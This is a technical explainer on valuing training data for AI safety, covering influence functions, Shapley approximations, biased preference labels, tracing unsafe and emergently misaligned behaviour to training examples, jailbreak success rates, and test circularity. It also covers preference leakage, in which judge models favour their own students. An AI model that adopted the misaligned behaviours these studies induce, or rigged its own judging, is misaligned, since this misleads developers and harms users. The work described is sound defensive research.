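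influence = −(gradient of target loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the example's loss)

A gradient lists how fast a loss changes with each of the model's parameters. H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves. With this sign convention, a positive influence means the example makes the model worse on the target set.

A simple example is a model with one parameter, θ, fitted to the training numbers 1, 2 and 6 by minimising the average of (θ − x)²/2. The best fit is the mean, θ = 3, and H is 1. The target is the number 2, so the target loss is 0.5 and its gradient is 1. The table compares the influence estimates with the results of refitting the model. Multiplying an example's influence by −1/3 estimates the effect of removing it from the three training examples.

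| Training number | Influence | Predicted change in target loss if removed | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | +0.67 | +1.50 |
| 2 | −1 | +0.33 | +0.63 |
| 6 | +3 | −1.00 | −0.38 |

The estimates rank the examples correctly and identify 6 as harmful, but the estimated effects are far from the actual ones. The estimate for removing 6 even implies a negative target loss, which is impossible. These errors arise because the formula describes a tiny change in weight, and removing a third of the data is a large change. Removing a single example from a large dataset is closer to what the formula assumes.

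The formula also assumes that the loss has one lowest point and that training has reached it. Neural networks meet neither condition, so researchers have to test the scores by retraining or checking whether the scores identify known errors.

### Cheaper approximations

Even one influence calculation is too large to do directly. The reward model that Min and colleagues studied had 42 million adjustable parameters, so its Hessian would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries. They used an existing shortcut, DataInf, which replaces the inverse Hessian with an average of simpler matrices, reducing the work to dot products between gradients. They also compressed each gradient from 42 million numbers to 65,000. For 100,000 examples, the compression cut the running time from 28.8 hours to a little over 11.

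A cruder method leaves out the Hessian and scores each example by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the target data's gradient. Examples that push the parameters in the same direction as the target data score high.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, found a way to approximate Shapley values without retraining. Training consists of many small steps, each using a batch of examples, and over one small step the target loss changes almost in proportion to the change in the parameters. An example's contribution at a step is then:

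contribution = learning rate × (target gradient · example's gradient)

The learning rate sets the size of the step. If the rate is 0.1, the target gradient is (1, 1) and an example's gradient is (2, 1), the example reduces the target loss by about 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. An example with a gradient of (−1, 0) would raise it by about 0.1. An example's value is the sum of its contributions over all the steps in which it appears.

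In tests on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, this approximation was generally within 10% of the true change in loss at each step. A version that also allows for interactions between examples in the same batch was within 4%. The method gave negative values to about 16% of the Pile, a large, already filtered collection of text for training language models. Removing that text made training faster and the model better.

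These values are specific to one training run. Wang and colleagues found that general text contributed most early in training, while text related to the target contributed more later. A copy of an example would probably also have a lower value if the model trained on it after learning from the original, so its value would partly depend on the order of the data.

For whole preference datasets, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, reduce the number of training runs from 2ⁿ − 1 to n. Ten datasets would need 10 runs instead of 1,023. The developer trains one model on each dataset and records how far it shifts the log-probability of each response from the original model's. To estimate the effect of a combination, the developer adds up the shifts:

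combined score = original log-probability + sum of the shifts from each dataset

For comparisons between responses to the same prompt, this is exact if the model trains on one dataset after another and every run reaches its optimum. Real training only approximates these conditions. Training in sequence also treats copies differently from training on pooled data. If B is a copy of A, training on A and then B shifts the probabilities twice, while training to the optimum on both at once gives the same result as training on A alone.

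### Finding biased labels in HH-RLHF

Influence scores can reveal the consistent mistakes that confident learning tends to miss. They compare the training data with a separate target set, so they can expose a bias if the target set is free of it.

Min and colleagues tested this on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. They took 15,000 training examples and made two biased versions, swapping 6.56% of the preference labels to favour longer responses in one and 4.17% to favour sycophantic responses in the other. They trained a reward model on each version, then computed every example's influence on a target set chosen to lack the bias. The target set for length had 2,629 comparisons in which the better response was also short, and the one for sycophancy had 171 in which the better response was helpful and objective.

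The influence scores separated swapped labels from the rest with an AUROC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy. The other scoring methods, including one based on the reward model's confidence in each label, reached about 0.6. The influence scores also caught more swapped labels than GPT-4o did at the same false-alarm rate.

The researchers then looked for length bias in the original labels, with nothing planted. They took the 100 examples with the most harmful influence and a random 100, and asked people which response was really better:

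| Sample | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most harmful by influence | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The 47% applies only to the flagged list. The random sample gives an estimate of 13% for the whole dataset, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 20%. Deleting the whole flagged list would also discard 38 correct labels, so it is better to have people re-label such a list.

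Swapping the labels of the most harmful examples and retraining improved accuracy on the two target sets. The same sets were used to choose which labels to swap, so the improvement is weaker evidence than it would be on separate data.

The results depend heavily on the target set. As few as 50 comparisons were enough to detect the bias, but with comparisons from HelpSteer2, a different preference dataset, the AUROC was only 0.62. A developer would therefore do better to have experts label a few dozen examples from the dataset under study than to borrow a larger set from elsewhere.

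### Tracing unsafe behaviour to its source

Researchers can also use these methods to search for the training examples responsible for a model's harmful behavior. The most direct way is to compute each example's influence on the harmful response. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that this works poorly for long responses, because most of the words are harmless and their gradients outweigh those of the few harmful ones.

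Their solution was to use a cleaner target. They had Llama Guard 3 pick out fewer than 200 suspicious training examples, had people confirm which were really unsafe, and searched for other examples with similar gradients. They tested it by hiding a few dozen unsafe exchanges among more than 41,000 ordinary conversations. They also added exchanges in which the assistant responded safely to a harmful request. Each method then chose 100 examples to remove, and the researchers retrained the model and tried 20 harmful prompts. These are the results for Llama 3 8B when the unsafe exchanges came from XSTest:

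| Method of choosing 100 examples | Unsafe examples among them | Successful attacks after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | – | 10 of 20 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 19 | 5 of 20 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57 | 10 of 20 |
| WildGuard | 59 | 3 of 20 |
| Data attribution | 57 | 1 of 20 |

Llama Guard 3 and data attribution found the same number of unsafe examples, but the retrained models behaved very differently. Pan and colleagues argue that attribution finds the examples that do the most damage. Another possible explanation is that Llama Guard 3 also removed many of the safe responses to harmful requests, which would have taught the model to refuse. Chance could also explain some of the gap, since there were only 20 test prompts and OpenAI's tool beat Llama Guard 3 after finding a third as many unsafe examples. With Gemma 2 9B, attacks succeeded on 3 prompts after filtering with attribution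 and on 4 after filtering with WildGuard.

Incidental details in a harmful response can also lead the search to the wrong training examples. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered a question about revenge with violent advice and mentioned identity checks and speech laws along the way. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training examples about legal terms and tax relief. The paper's method replaces the response with a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, such as "evil", and estimates how much each training example strengthens the model's activation along that direction. For the revenge question, this method pointed to examples about criminality and historical oppression.

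Concept Influence was tested on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Each of the four datasets was half benign and half bad. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining made the model less "evil" in every case, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the highest-scoring 10–20% of examples could produce a worse model than training on the full dataset.

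A faster version skips the gradients and measures how strongly each example activates the trait direction in the original model. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with nearly 20 minutes for the full method. It worked well when the bad data resembled the trait, but sometimes failed completely when the bad data consisted of mistakes in school mathematics, which don't resemble evil behavior.

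Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, published in September, asked a harder question. All their training examples were bad, so a classifier that separates good from bad would be little help. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and it then gave misaligned answers to about 45% of unrelated questions. They removed a fifth of the examples in several ways, retraining 12 times for each:

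| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

So some bad examples are worse than others, and the influence scores contain information that WildGuard's harm scores don't. The researchers split the data into tenths by influence and trained on each separately. Misalignment mostly rose with influence across the whole range, so the scores can rank ordinary examples as well as extreme ones.

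Removing the most influential fifth still lowered misalignment by only 5 points. The likely reason is redundancy, since a random 5% of the data made the model about as misaligned as the full set did. As with A and B in the worked example, removing one part does little if the rest has the same effect. A developer who found such data in a training set should remove all of it, including the examples with low scores.

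It is also unclear what makes an example influential. Overconfident and plainly wrong advice tended to have higher influence scores, but selecting examples by those qualities changed the model's behaviour less than selecting them by influence.

### Whether a few examples hold most of the value

If value is concentrated in a few examples, a developer could train on those and skip the rest. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, report an impressive result of this kind for models that reason in writing before they answer. They trained a small classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether it was going to refuse. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal was high during the reasoning and then dropped sharply just before the answer. The researchers selected the 700 training examples with the largest drop from the roughly 40,000 they had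 taken from WildJailbreak. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on two tests:

| Model and test | Before training | 700 selected examples | All 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, JailbreakBench | 31.2% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| R1-7B, WildJailbreak | 38.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| R1-8B, JailbreakBench | 32.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| R1-8B, WildJailbreak | 19.0% | 6.0% | 2.0% |

Less than 2% of the data achieved between 76% and 93% of the improvement. The smaller set also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test less than the full set did. On WildJailbreak, however, it left three to six times as many successful attacks as the full set.

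This is good evidence that these models need fewer than 40,000 examples, but it isn't evidence that the 700 are unusually useful. A random 700 might have done nearly as well, and the researchers don't report that comparison.

In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (November 2026), Li, Yu and colleagues do include random samples. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into a large number of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as "biological weapons". They kept the features that appear more often in safety data than in general data. They then selected 1,200 prompts from TRIDENT-Edge, the part of TRIDENT that includes jailbreaks, by repeatedly adding the prompt with the most new features per word. They also added 1,200 harmless prompts that look dangerous, which a language model had rewritten until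 a guard model flagged them.

The table shows the results for a Llama 3.1 model without earlier safety training, averaged over six measures of unsafe responses and five tests of unnecessary refusals:

| Training data | Examples | Unsafe responses | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected and rewritten set | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% |
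| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |
| WildJailbreak, random | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% |

The new set had the best balance of the two error rates, including with a second model, Qwen3.5-9B. But a random 2,400 examples from TRIDENT-Edge made the Llama model almost as safe as all 19,000 did, which suggests that many of the examples are redundant. If a few examples held most of the value, a random eighth would usually miss most of them. For WildJailbreak, however, the full set was clearly better than a random sample.

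Much of the new set's advantage comes from its mixture of prompts. When the researchers trained the Llama model on 2,400 examples of the selected safety data alone, it refused 56% of harmless prompts. When they trained it on 2,400 of the rewritten harmless prompts alone, it gave unsafe responses 27% of the time.

In a separate experiment, the researchers used several methods to choose sets of 1,200 prompts from another part of TRIDENT, then trained the same model on each set to isolate the effect of the selection method. Averaged over the six safety measures, the unsafe rate was 13.1% for random prompts, 12.2% for prompts chosen by clustering their embeddings, and 8.9% for prompts chosen by features. Careful selection therefore helps, but much less than one might infer from the comparison between 2,400 and 262,000 examples.

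Selection can also improve ordinary chat data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that their fastest method rated safest gave the same instruction-following score with an "evil" score of 0.8, a small safety gain in absolute terms.

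### Why values don't carry over

An example's value changes with the target set, the model and the rest of the training data, so a value published like a label next to each example may not apply when any of these differ.

Li and colleagues' results show how much an example's measured value depends on the target set. Their safety prompts would look excellent on a target set of harmful requests, because training on them alone cut unsafe responses to 2%, but would look damaging on a target set of harmless requests. Tamine and colleagues likewise found that a preference dataset's value varied with the reward model used to score the results. A target set that shares an origin with the training data causes another problem, which the next section covers.

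Values also differ between models. Paulo and colleagues scored the same bad advice with models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. For car advice, most rank correlations between models were between 0.3 and 0.6, and for career and educational advice some were negative. Scores from two training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Scores from models in the same family weren't noticeably more similar than scores from models in different families. Filtering OLMo's training data usually had less effect with another model's scores than with OLMo's own. A developer who changes the base model should therefore recompute the values.

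Different methods give different scores even on the same model. In three of Kowal and colleagues' four datasets, scores from ordinary influence functions and Concept Influence correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45, although both methods use gradients and both found examples whose removal made the model safer.

The dependence on other data is the hardest to deal with, because developers usually add or remove examples in groups. In the three-source example, A and B are worth 10 points each by themselves, but together they are still worth 10. Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, published in October, measured such effects in text written by language models. Their data concerned general knowledge and reasoning, not safety. They built groups of examples whose average individual values were nearly identical, but drew some groups from a single topic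 and others from as many as 20. They then measured the value of each whole group:

group value = target loss without the group − target loss with the group

The group values varied much more than the averages of the individual values. To see whether this mattered, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on groups chosen in three ways and averaged its accuracy over six tests of reasoning, coding and following instructions:

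| How they chose the groups | Groups of 128 | Groups of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 34.2% | 34.0% |
| By average individual value | 33.5% | 34.2% |
| By group value | 35.2% | 35.2% |

Choosing examples by their individual values was no better than choosing at random. Choosing by group values helped by only about a point, and calculating them takes a lot of compute because each one requires training on the group.

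Jiao and Xiong also give a way to tell which groups need this treatment. Individual values are most misleading when the examples in a group push the model in different directions, so some of their effects cancel out. They measured the spread of the gradients within each group, then calculated the true group value only for the fifth of groups with the widest spread. This recovered 75% of the groups that really belonged in the top tenth, compared with 20% when they picked the fifth at random. Using the Vendi score instead of gradient spread recovered 44%.

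These results come from models with 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so the effect may be larger or smaller in bigger models. But individual values are likely to be wrong when a dataset contains many rewordings of the same request, as safety datasets often do. Before deleting 1,000 low-value examples, a developer should retrain with all 1,000 removed and compare the result to retraining with 1,000 random examples removed, using several seeds for each.

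## Circularity: when the data and the test share an origin

Circularity is the inflation of a dataset's quality score that occurs when the dataset and the test used to score it share an origin. An example's measured value depends on the target set, so a developer who builds the target set the same way as the training data will probably overrate that data. The same problem can affect any score that comes from training a model on the dataset and then testing the model.

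Unlike contamination, circularity can occur even when the training data and the test have no items in common. Suppose a team has one language model write 10,000 prompts under one policy, trains a guard on 9,000 of them and tests it on the other 1,000. Even if all 1,000 are new requests, they have the same categories, phrasing and kinds of labelling mistake as the training prompts, and deleting duplicates won't change that. Circularity can also happen by accident. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which describes a system for evaluating machine-written reports, warns that a text's generator and its scorer may happen to use the same underlying model or a similar prompt.

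Training data and a test can share a taxonomy, generator, judge or filter, and many datasets share several of these with their own test.

### A shared taxonomy

When the training data and the test follow the same taxonomy, they omit the same harms and draw the same boundaries. If the taxonomy leaves out impersonation, the guard isn't trained to flag it and the test doesn't include it, so the guard would get the same score whether it blocked every impersonation attempt or none.

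Some gaps of this kind are large. Kang and colleagues tested guards on Instagram's rules and found an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. They suggest that guard developers have neglected some categories. A developer who tested only the usual categories would miss this weakness.

Taking test prompts from elsewhere doesn't remove the circularity if the developer then uses the original taxonomy to select them, as *SingGuard-NSFA* did. The guard's high F1 on those prompts is good evidence, but only about the risks in that taxonomy.

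### A shared generator

*HaloGuard 1.0* warns that machine-written prompts tend to be too clean, too explicit and too uniform in grammar, and that a classifier may learn these features instead of harmful intent. If the same model also writes the test, relying on these features can raise the classifier's score. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a guard project in which one model, dolphin-2.7-mixtral-8x7b, wrote queries for both training and evaluation. The guard's scores may therefore be too high, and testing on those queries can't show whether they are.

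HaloGuard's developers tried to make their prompts less uniform by imitating writing styles sampled from many collections of text, correcting for the generator's tendency to write more than requested, and rewriting some prompts to sound more human. They also kept prompts from public benchmarks out of their final test set. This makes overlap with those benchmarks less likely, but presumably leaves a test made up mostly of their own synthetic prompts.

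*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) shows how badly a synthetic test can mislead in principle. The researchers trained an image classifier on correctly labelled synthetic images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. Testing it only on synthetic images wouldn't have revealed its poor performance on real ones. But the researchers had designed this classifier to fail. For models they trained normally on synthetic images, errors on synthetic tests were at least a rough guide to errors on real images.

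Training on a model's own output doesn't always reinforce its weaknesses either. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) studied a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Models often assume that it does if the two sentences share the same words. Contrary to Zhang and Pavlick's expectation, training Llama 2 7B on examples from another copy of the same model didn't consistently make this habit worse. But when they selected only synthetic examples that fitted the habit, accuracy on the sentence pairs that contradict it fell towards zero.

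### A shared judge

If one judge labels both the training data and the test, a guard can score well by copying the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge mislabels 60 of 1,000 test items, and two guards each make 40 errors on the other 940:

| | Guard trained on the judge's labels | Guard trained on independent labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's mistakes that it repeats | 50 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 95% | 90% |
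| True accuracy | 91% | 96% |

The test ranks the worse guard first. More data from the same judge wouldn't help, because the new labels would contain the same kinds of mistakes.

Classifiers do copy such mistakes. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) used language models to label several datasets, including one of toxic comments, and trained a small classifier on the labels. On the toxic comments, both the labelling model and the classifier did poorly on the rarer class. This could be detected because trusted labels were also available for comparison. In real chat logs the rarer class is usually the harmful one, so such errors would be especially serious for a guard.

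### A shared filter

Dataset makers often delete items on which labellers disagree. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the hardest cases. Suppose 150 of 1,000 test prompts are borderline, and a guard model classifies 98% of the clear prompts and 60% of the borderline ones correctly. Its accuracy on all 1,000 is 92.3%. If the makers delete the borderline prompts from the test, the guard model's measured accuracy rises to 98%. If they also delete similar prompts from the training data, they remove examples that could have taught the model where the boundary lies.

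Keeping only the items that every labeler agrees on can remove much of a dataset. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) had three language models label 32,460 conversations, and the models did not all agree on 12,327 of them (38%). The researchers sent those conversations to people instead of deleting them. Keeping only the unanimous items would have made the test much easier.

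### Preference leakage

The best measurements of circularity come from chatbot training, where one model writes the training responses and the same model, or a related one, later judges the results. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, define the problem with three models: a generator G, a student trained on G's responses, and a judge J. Leakage occurs when:

E[J's score for the student, where J is related to G] > E[J′'s score for the student, where J′ is unrelated to G]

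E is the average over prompts and the student's responses, and J′ has to be as good a judge as J. The idea is that the student picks up G's style, format and wording, and J rewards them regardless of quality. J and G can be related in three ways:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because a developer fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's output.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

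In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the trained copies against each other, in pairs, on 1,305 questions from two chatbot benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

Let W(i, j) be the win rate of generator i's student according to judge j. For each student, the researchers calculate:

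inflation for student i = (W(i, i) − average) / average

Here the average is of W(i, i) and W(i, j). The leakage score is the mean inflation for the two students in a pair. If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the leakage score is 10/50, or 20%. These are the scores averaged over the two benchmarks:

| Generators and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
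|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Every large score involves Gemini. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that neither judge favours its own student. They could also mean that both judges favour the same student, because a score based on the difference between two judges can't detect a bias they share.

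The researchers then varied the relationship between generator and judge, using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Leakage is smaller when the models are less closely related. However, the 2.8% may understate the effect of a shared family, because the judges in that test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are weaker models and may have been less consistent.

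The score also depends on the training method. It was 23.6% for students that imitated the generator's responses and 5.2% for students that learned from its choices between pairs of responses. A developer therefore has more reason to use an unrelated judge when a model writes refusals for a chatbot to imitate than when it only labels preferences.

Style explains part of the leakage. The judges could hardly tell which responses came from their own students, but a small classifier identified the right student 82% of the time. In a follow-up with a newer Gemini judge, the researchers had another model rewrite the responses to remove their distinctive style. The score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and the score for Llama and Gemini fell from 18.8% to 14.6%.

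These experiments used general questions, so they don't show how large the effect is for safety data. Leakage was smallest for questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. Whether a refusal was appropriate is often a matter of opinion, so leakage in safety evaluations could well be substantial.

### Who made WildGuardMix

WildGuardMix shares some of its origins with its own test but not all of them. Rao and colleagues describe how they made the two parts:

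| | Training part | Test part |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Synthetic prompts, real user prompts, and prompts that people wrote for older datasets | Synthetic prompts from the same process |
| Responses | Several language models, including GPT-4 | The same process |
| Labels | Mainly GPT-4 for synthetic items and OpenAI's moderation tool for real user prompts | Three people per item, by majority vote |
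| Check | People re-labelled 500 items and agreed with GPT-4 on 82–95%, depending on the label | GPT-4 re-labelled the items, and the researchers re-read those where it disagreed |

The taxonomy and much of the generation process are therefore the same, but people labelled the test, so a shared judge is much less of a concern. GPT-4 still had some influence, because the researchers re-read only the items where it disagreed with the people, and their review could therefore only move labels towards GPT-4's view. They also removed items on which no two annotators agreed. There were probably few of these, because three annotators could all disagree only if one answered "unsure".

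The guard's scores don't settle whether the shared process helped it. These are F1 scores for harmful prompts:

| Model | Average of five public tests | WildGuardMix test, plain prompts | WildGuardMix test, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86.1 | 91.7 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | 84.6 | 93.4 | 81.6 |
| Aegis Guard (defensive) | 80.0 | 82.0 | 74.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 77.0 | 85.6 | 46.1 |

The two models with ties to the training data do best on the WildGuardMix test. But they also do best on the public tests, and the other guards may just be worse at recognising jailbreaks.

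Rao and colleagues also retrained their guard without each kind of data in turn. Removing the synthetic jailbreaks lowered F1 on the test's jailbreaks by 8.4 points and the public average by only 1.5. Circularity would produce that gap, but jailbreak training should help most on jailbreaks anyway, and the public tests contain few of them. By contrast, removing the plain synthetic prompts lowered the public average by 2.5 points and slightly raised the overall score on the WildGuardMix test. None of these comparisons measures how much the shared process raised the guard's score.

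### Fence and its real test queries

In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) used a synthetic training set but tested on real data. They built guards for two financial applications at JPMorgan Chase, one to detect prompt injection and the other to detect off-topic questions. For each guard, they took harmless queries from the bank's logs and had a language model write an equal number of unsafe ones. A second model tried to tell the synthetic queries from the real ones and explained its choices, and they used those explanations to make the next batch more realistic.

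Every unsafe query in the training data was synthetic and every safe one was real, so a guard could separate the two perfectly by detecting machine-written text, without learning anything about safety. The validation set for prompt injection had the same pattern, so it couldn't reveal the problem. The same confusion affected the second model. When the researchers let its instructions evolve, it drifted from detecting synthetic text to detecting harmful text, so they had to keep the instructions fixed.

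The test sets contained only real queries with human labels, including 114 unsafe ones for prompt injection and 46 for off-topic questions. A guard that had learned only to detect machine-written text would fail on them. The researchers report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes:

| Training data for the same small model | Prompt injection | Off-topic questions |
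|---|---|---|
| Full process | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Single attempt, without feedback | 0.86 | 0.45 |

The prompt injection result is good evidence that the synthetic data taught the guard something useful. The off-topic result is less convincing, because the guard's accuracy was 76% and a guard that called every query safe would have reached 77%. Lakara and colleagues don't give scores on the validation sets, so the difference between performance on synthetic and real data is unknown.

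### A crossed design

A developer can measure the effect of a shared generator by making two datasets that differ only in which model wrote them. Both should have the same policy, topics, size and share of harmful items, with labels from the same people. The developer trains one guard on each dataset and tests both guards on held-out prompts from each generator. Suppose these are the F1 scores:

| Trained on | Test from generator A | Test from generator B | Human-written test |
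|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Generator B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

shared-origin gap = (0.92 + 0.90) / 2 − (0.80 + 0.78) / 2 = 0.12

This is better than comparing 0.92 with 0.80 directly, because test B might just be harder than test A. The formula includes each test and each training set once among the matching pairs and once among the crossed pairs. If one test is harder for both guards by the same amount, that difference cancels out.

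The gap can still have causes other than writing style. Even with the same instructions, generator A might write more about fraud and generator B more about weapons, or one might write longer prompts or more explicit threats. Contamination, in the form of near-duplicates between a generator's training and test prompts, would also raise the matching scores. If the datasets had different labellers, the gap would include differences in how they applied the policy. A developer can narrow down these causes by matching the prompts on topic and length, removing near-duplicates, and repeating the experiment with several random seeds.

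A gap of zero wouldn't prove that the scores are realistic, because both generators might write in the same artificial way. The human-written test helps check for this. In the example, both guards do worse on it than on either synthetic test, and the guard trained on B overtakes the one trained on A. The scores could be lower because the generators share habits or because the human prompts are harder. Adding a guard trained on human-written prompts would help separate these explanations.

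*Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) found that language models used as moderators did well on synthetic hate speech but poorly on real posts, partly because the real posts were less explicit. Some projects already report results on two kinds of test data. *EMBGuard* (2026), which describes a guard for robots and other physical agents, gives separate results for 563 held-out items from its own dataset and 329 items its developers curated by hand.

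Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, ran a crossed experiment with three models. Each wrote texts in four languages, including Bemba and Aymara, then ranked all three models' translations into English. The table shows the average ranks, where 1 is best:

| Translator | Gemini 2.5 Pro's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude Opus 4's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
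| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own benchmark. The bias is a model's rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two. For Claude this is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78) / 2 = −0.55, or about half a place better in a ranking of three.

They then replaced the judges with an unrelated translation metric, so that only the choice of texts could favour a model. GPT-4.1's bias hardly changed, from −0.29 to −0.24, while Claude's fell from −0.55 to −0.09. Most of GPT-4.1's advantage therefore seems to come from its texts, and most of Claude's from its judging. Keeping only the most varied quarter of each model's texts reduced the test-set bias for all three models, which is another reason to measure diversity.

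This is an extreme case because the models wrote repetitively in these languages. With English chatbot prompts, the bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude, although it was still −0.21 for GPT-4.1. *Silencer* (2025) tested seven models as both benchmark writers and test-takers, and some did worse than expected on model-written benchmarks. A developer therefore can't correct for circularity by subtracting a standard amount.

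### Judges from different vendors

A simple check on a shared judge is to have another company's model re-label a sample. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 both to provide the reward during training and to judge how harmful the trained models' answers were. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash re-judged 300 requests and agreed with Claude at a kappa of 0.88. The comparisons between models also came out the same, so a preference peculiar to Claude is unlikely to have produced them.

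With more resources, a researcher can have every judge score every generator's responses. *aipsy-judge* (2026) describes a study of psychological safety in which models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote responses and judged all of them. The researcher can then see whether a judge favours its own company's responses more than the other judges do.

Such biases vary by model. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to favour their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bias was often small, but the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was about the same size, at 0.02.

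Some benchmark makers go further and argue that using several vendors removes circularity. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) makes this argument for a benchmark with a GPT-5 Mini generator, seven tested models and judges from three providers. It adds that errors in the reference answers affect all models equally and so don't distort the rankings. But a model that makes the same errors as the reference answers gains from them, as the guard in the shared-judge example did. Models from different vendors can also learn the same mistakes from the same web pages. Using several vendors reduces the risk of a bias specific to one of them, but only a check by people or against known facts can reveal errors they all share.

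### Held-out categories

A developer can partly test the effect of a shared taxonomy by removing one category from the training data and keeping it in the test. Suppose a guard catches 90% of fraud prompts when its training data includes fraud and 65% when it doesn't. The 65% is a rough estimate of how well the guard would handle a new harm similar to fraud. Repeating this for each category shows which kinds of harm the guard can detect when trained only on the others.

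*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that its small guard remained robust on categories it hadn't seen. Such results can be too optimistic. The held-out prompts usually come from the same generator as the rest, so the guard may recognise their style. If the held-out category is fraud, some fraud prompts may also remain in the training data under another label, such as privacy. And a developer can only hold out harms they have already listed, so the test can't measure how the guard would handle a harm nobody thought to include.

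*ProGuard* (2025) describes a different test, in which a guard receives a policy with half its categories randomly removed and must decide whether unsafe content falls inside or outside the remaining ones. This was difficult for most models. The test is useful for checking whether a guard can notice a gap in its policy, but the guard may have learned about the missing harms in training.

### Relabelling under one policy in GuardZoo

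Relabelling several datasets under one policy rules out differences in policy as the cause of a low transfer score. Mo and colleagues did this for their benchmark, GuardZoo, which combines parts of nine datasets, including Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails and ToxicChat:

1. They merged the datasets' categories into 15.
2. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku each labelled every conversation as safe or unsafe and chose the categories.
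3. If all three agreed on everything, the researchers accepted the label. This settled 20,133 conversations.
4. People decided the other 12,327.

They set aside ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset as an outside test, and split the other seven into training and test data. The table shows the F1 scores of guards that they fine-tuned on the training data:

| Guard | Same seven sources | Two held-out sources |
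|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.5 | 66.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 90.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 91.4 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.3 | 36.9 |

The guards perform almost equally on the familiar sources but very differently on the others. All the labels follow one policy, so differences in how the original datasets define harm can't explain the drop in performance.

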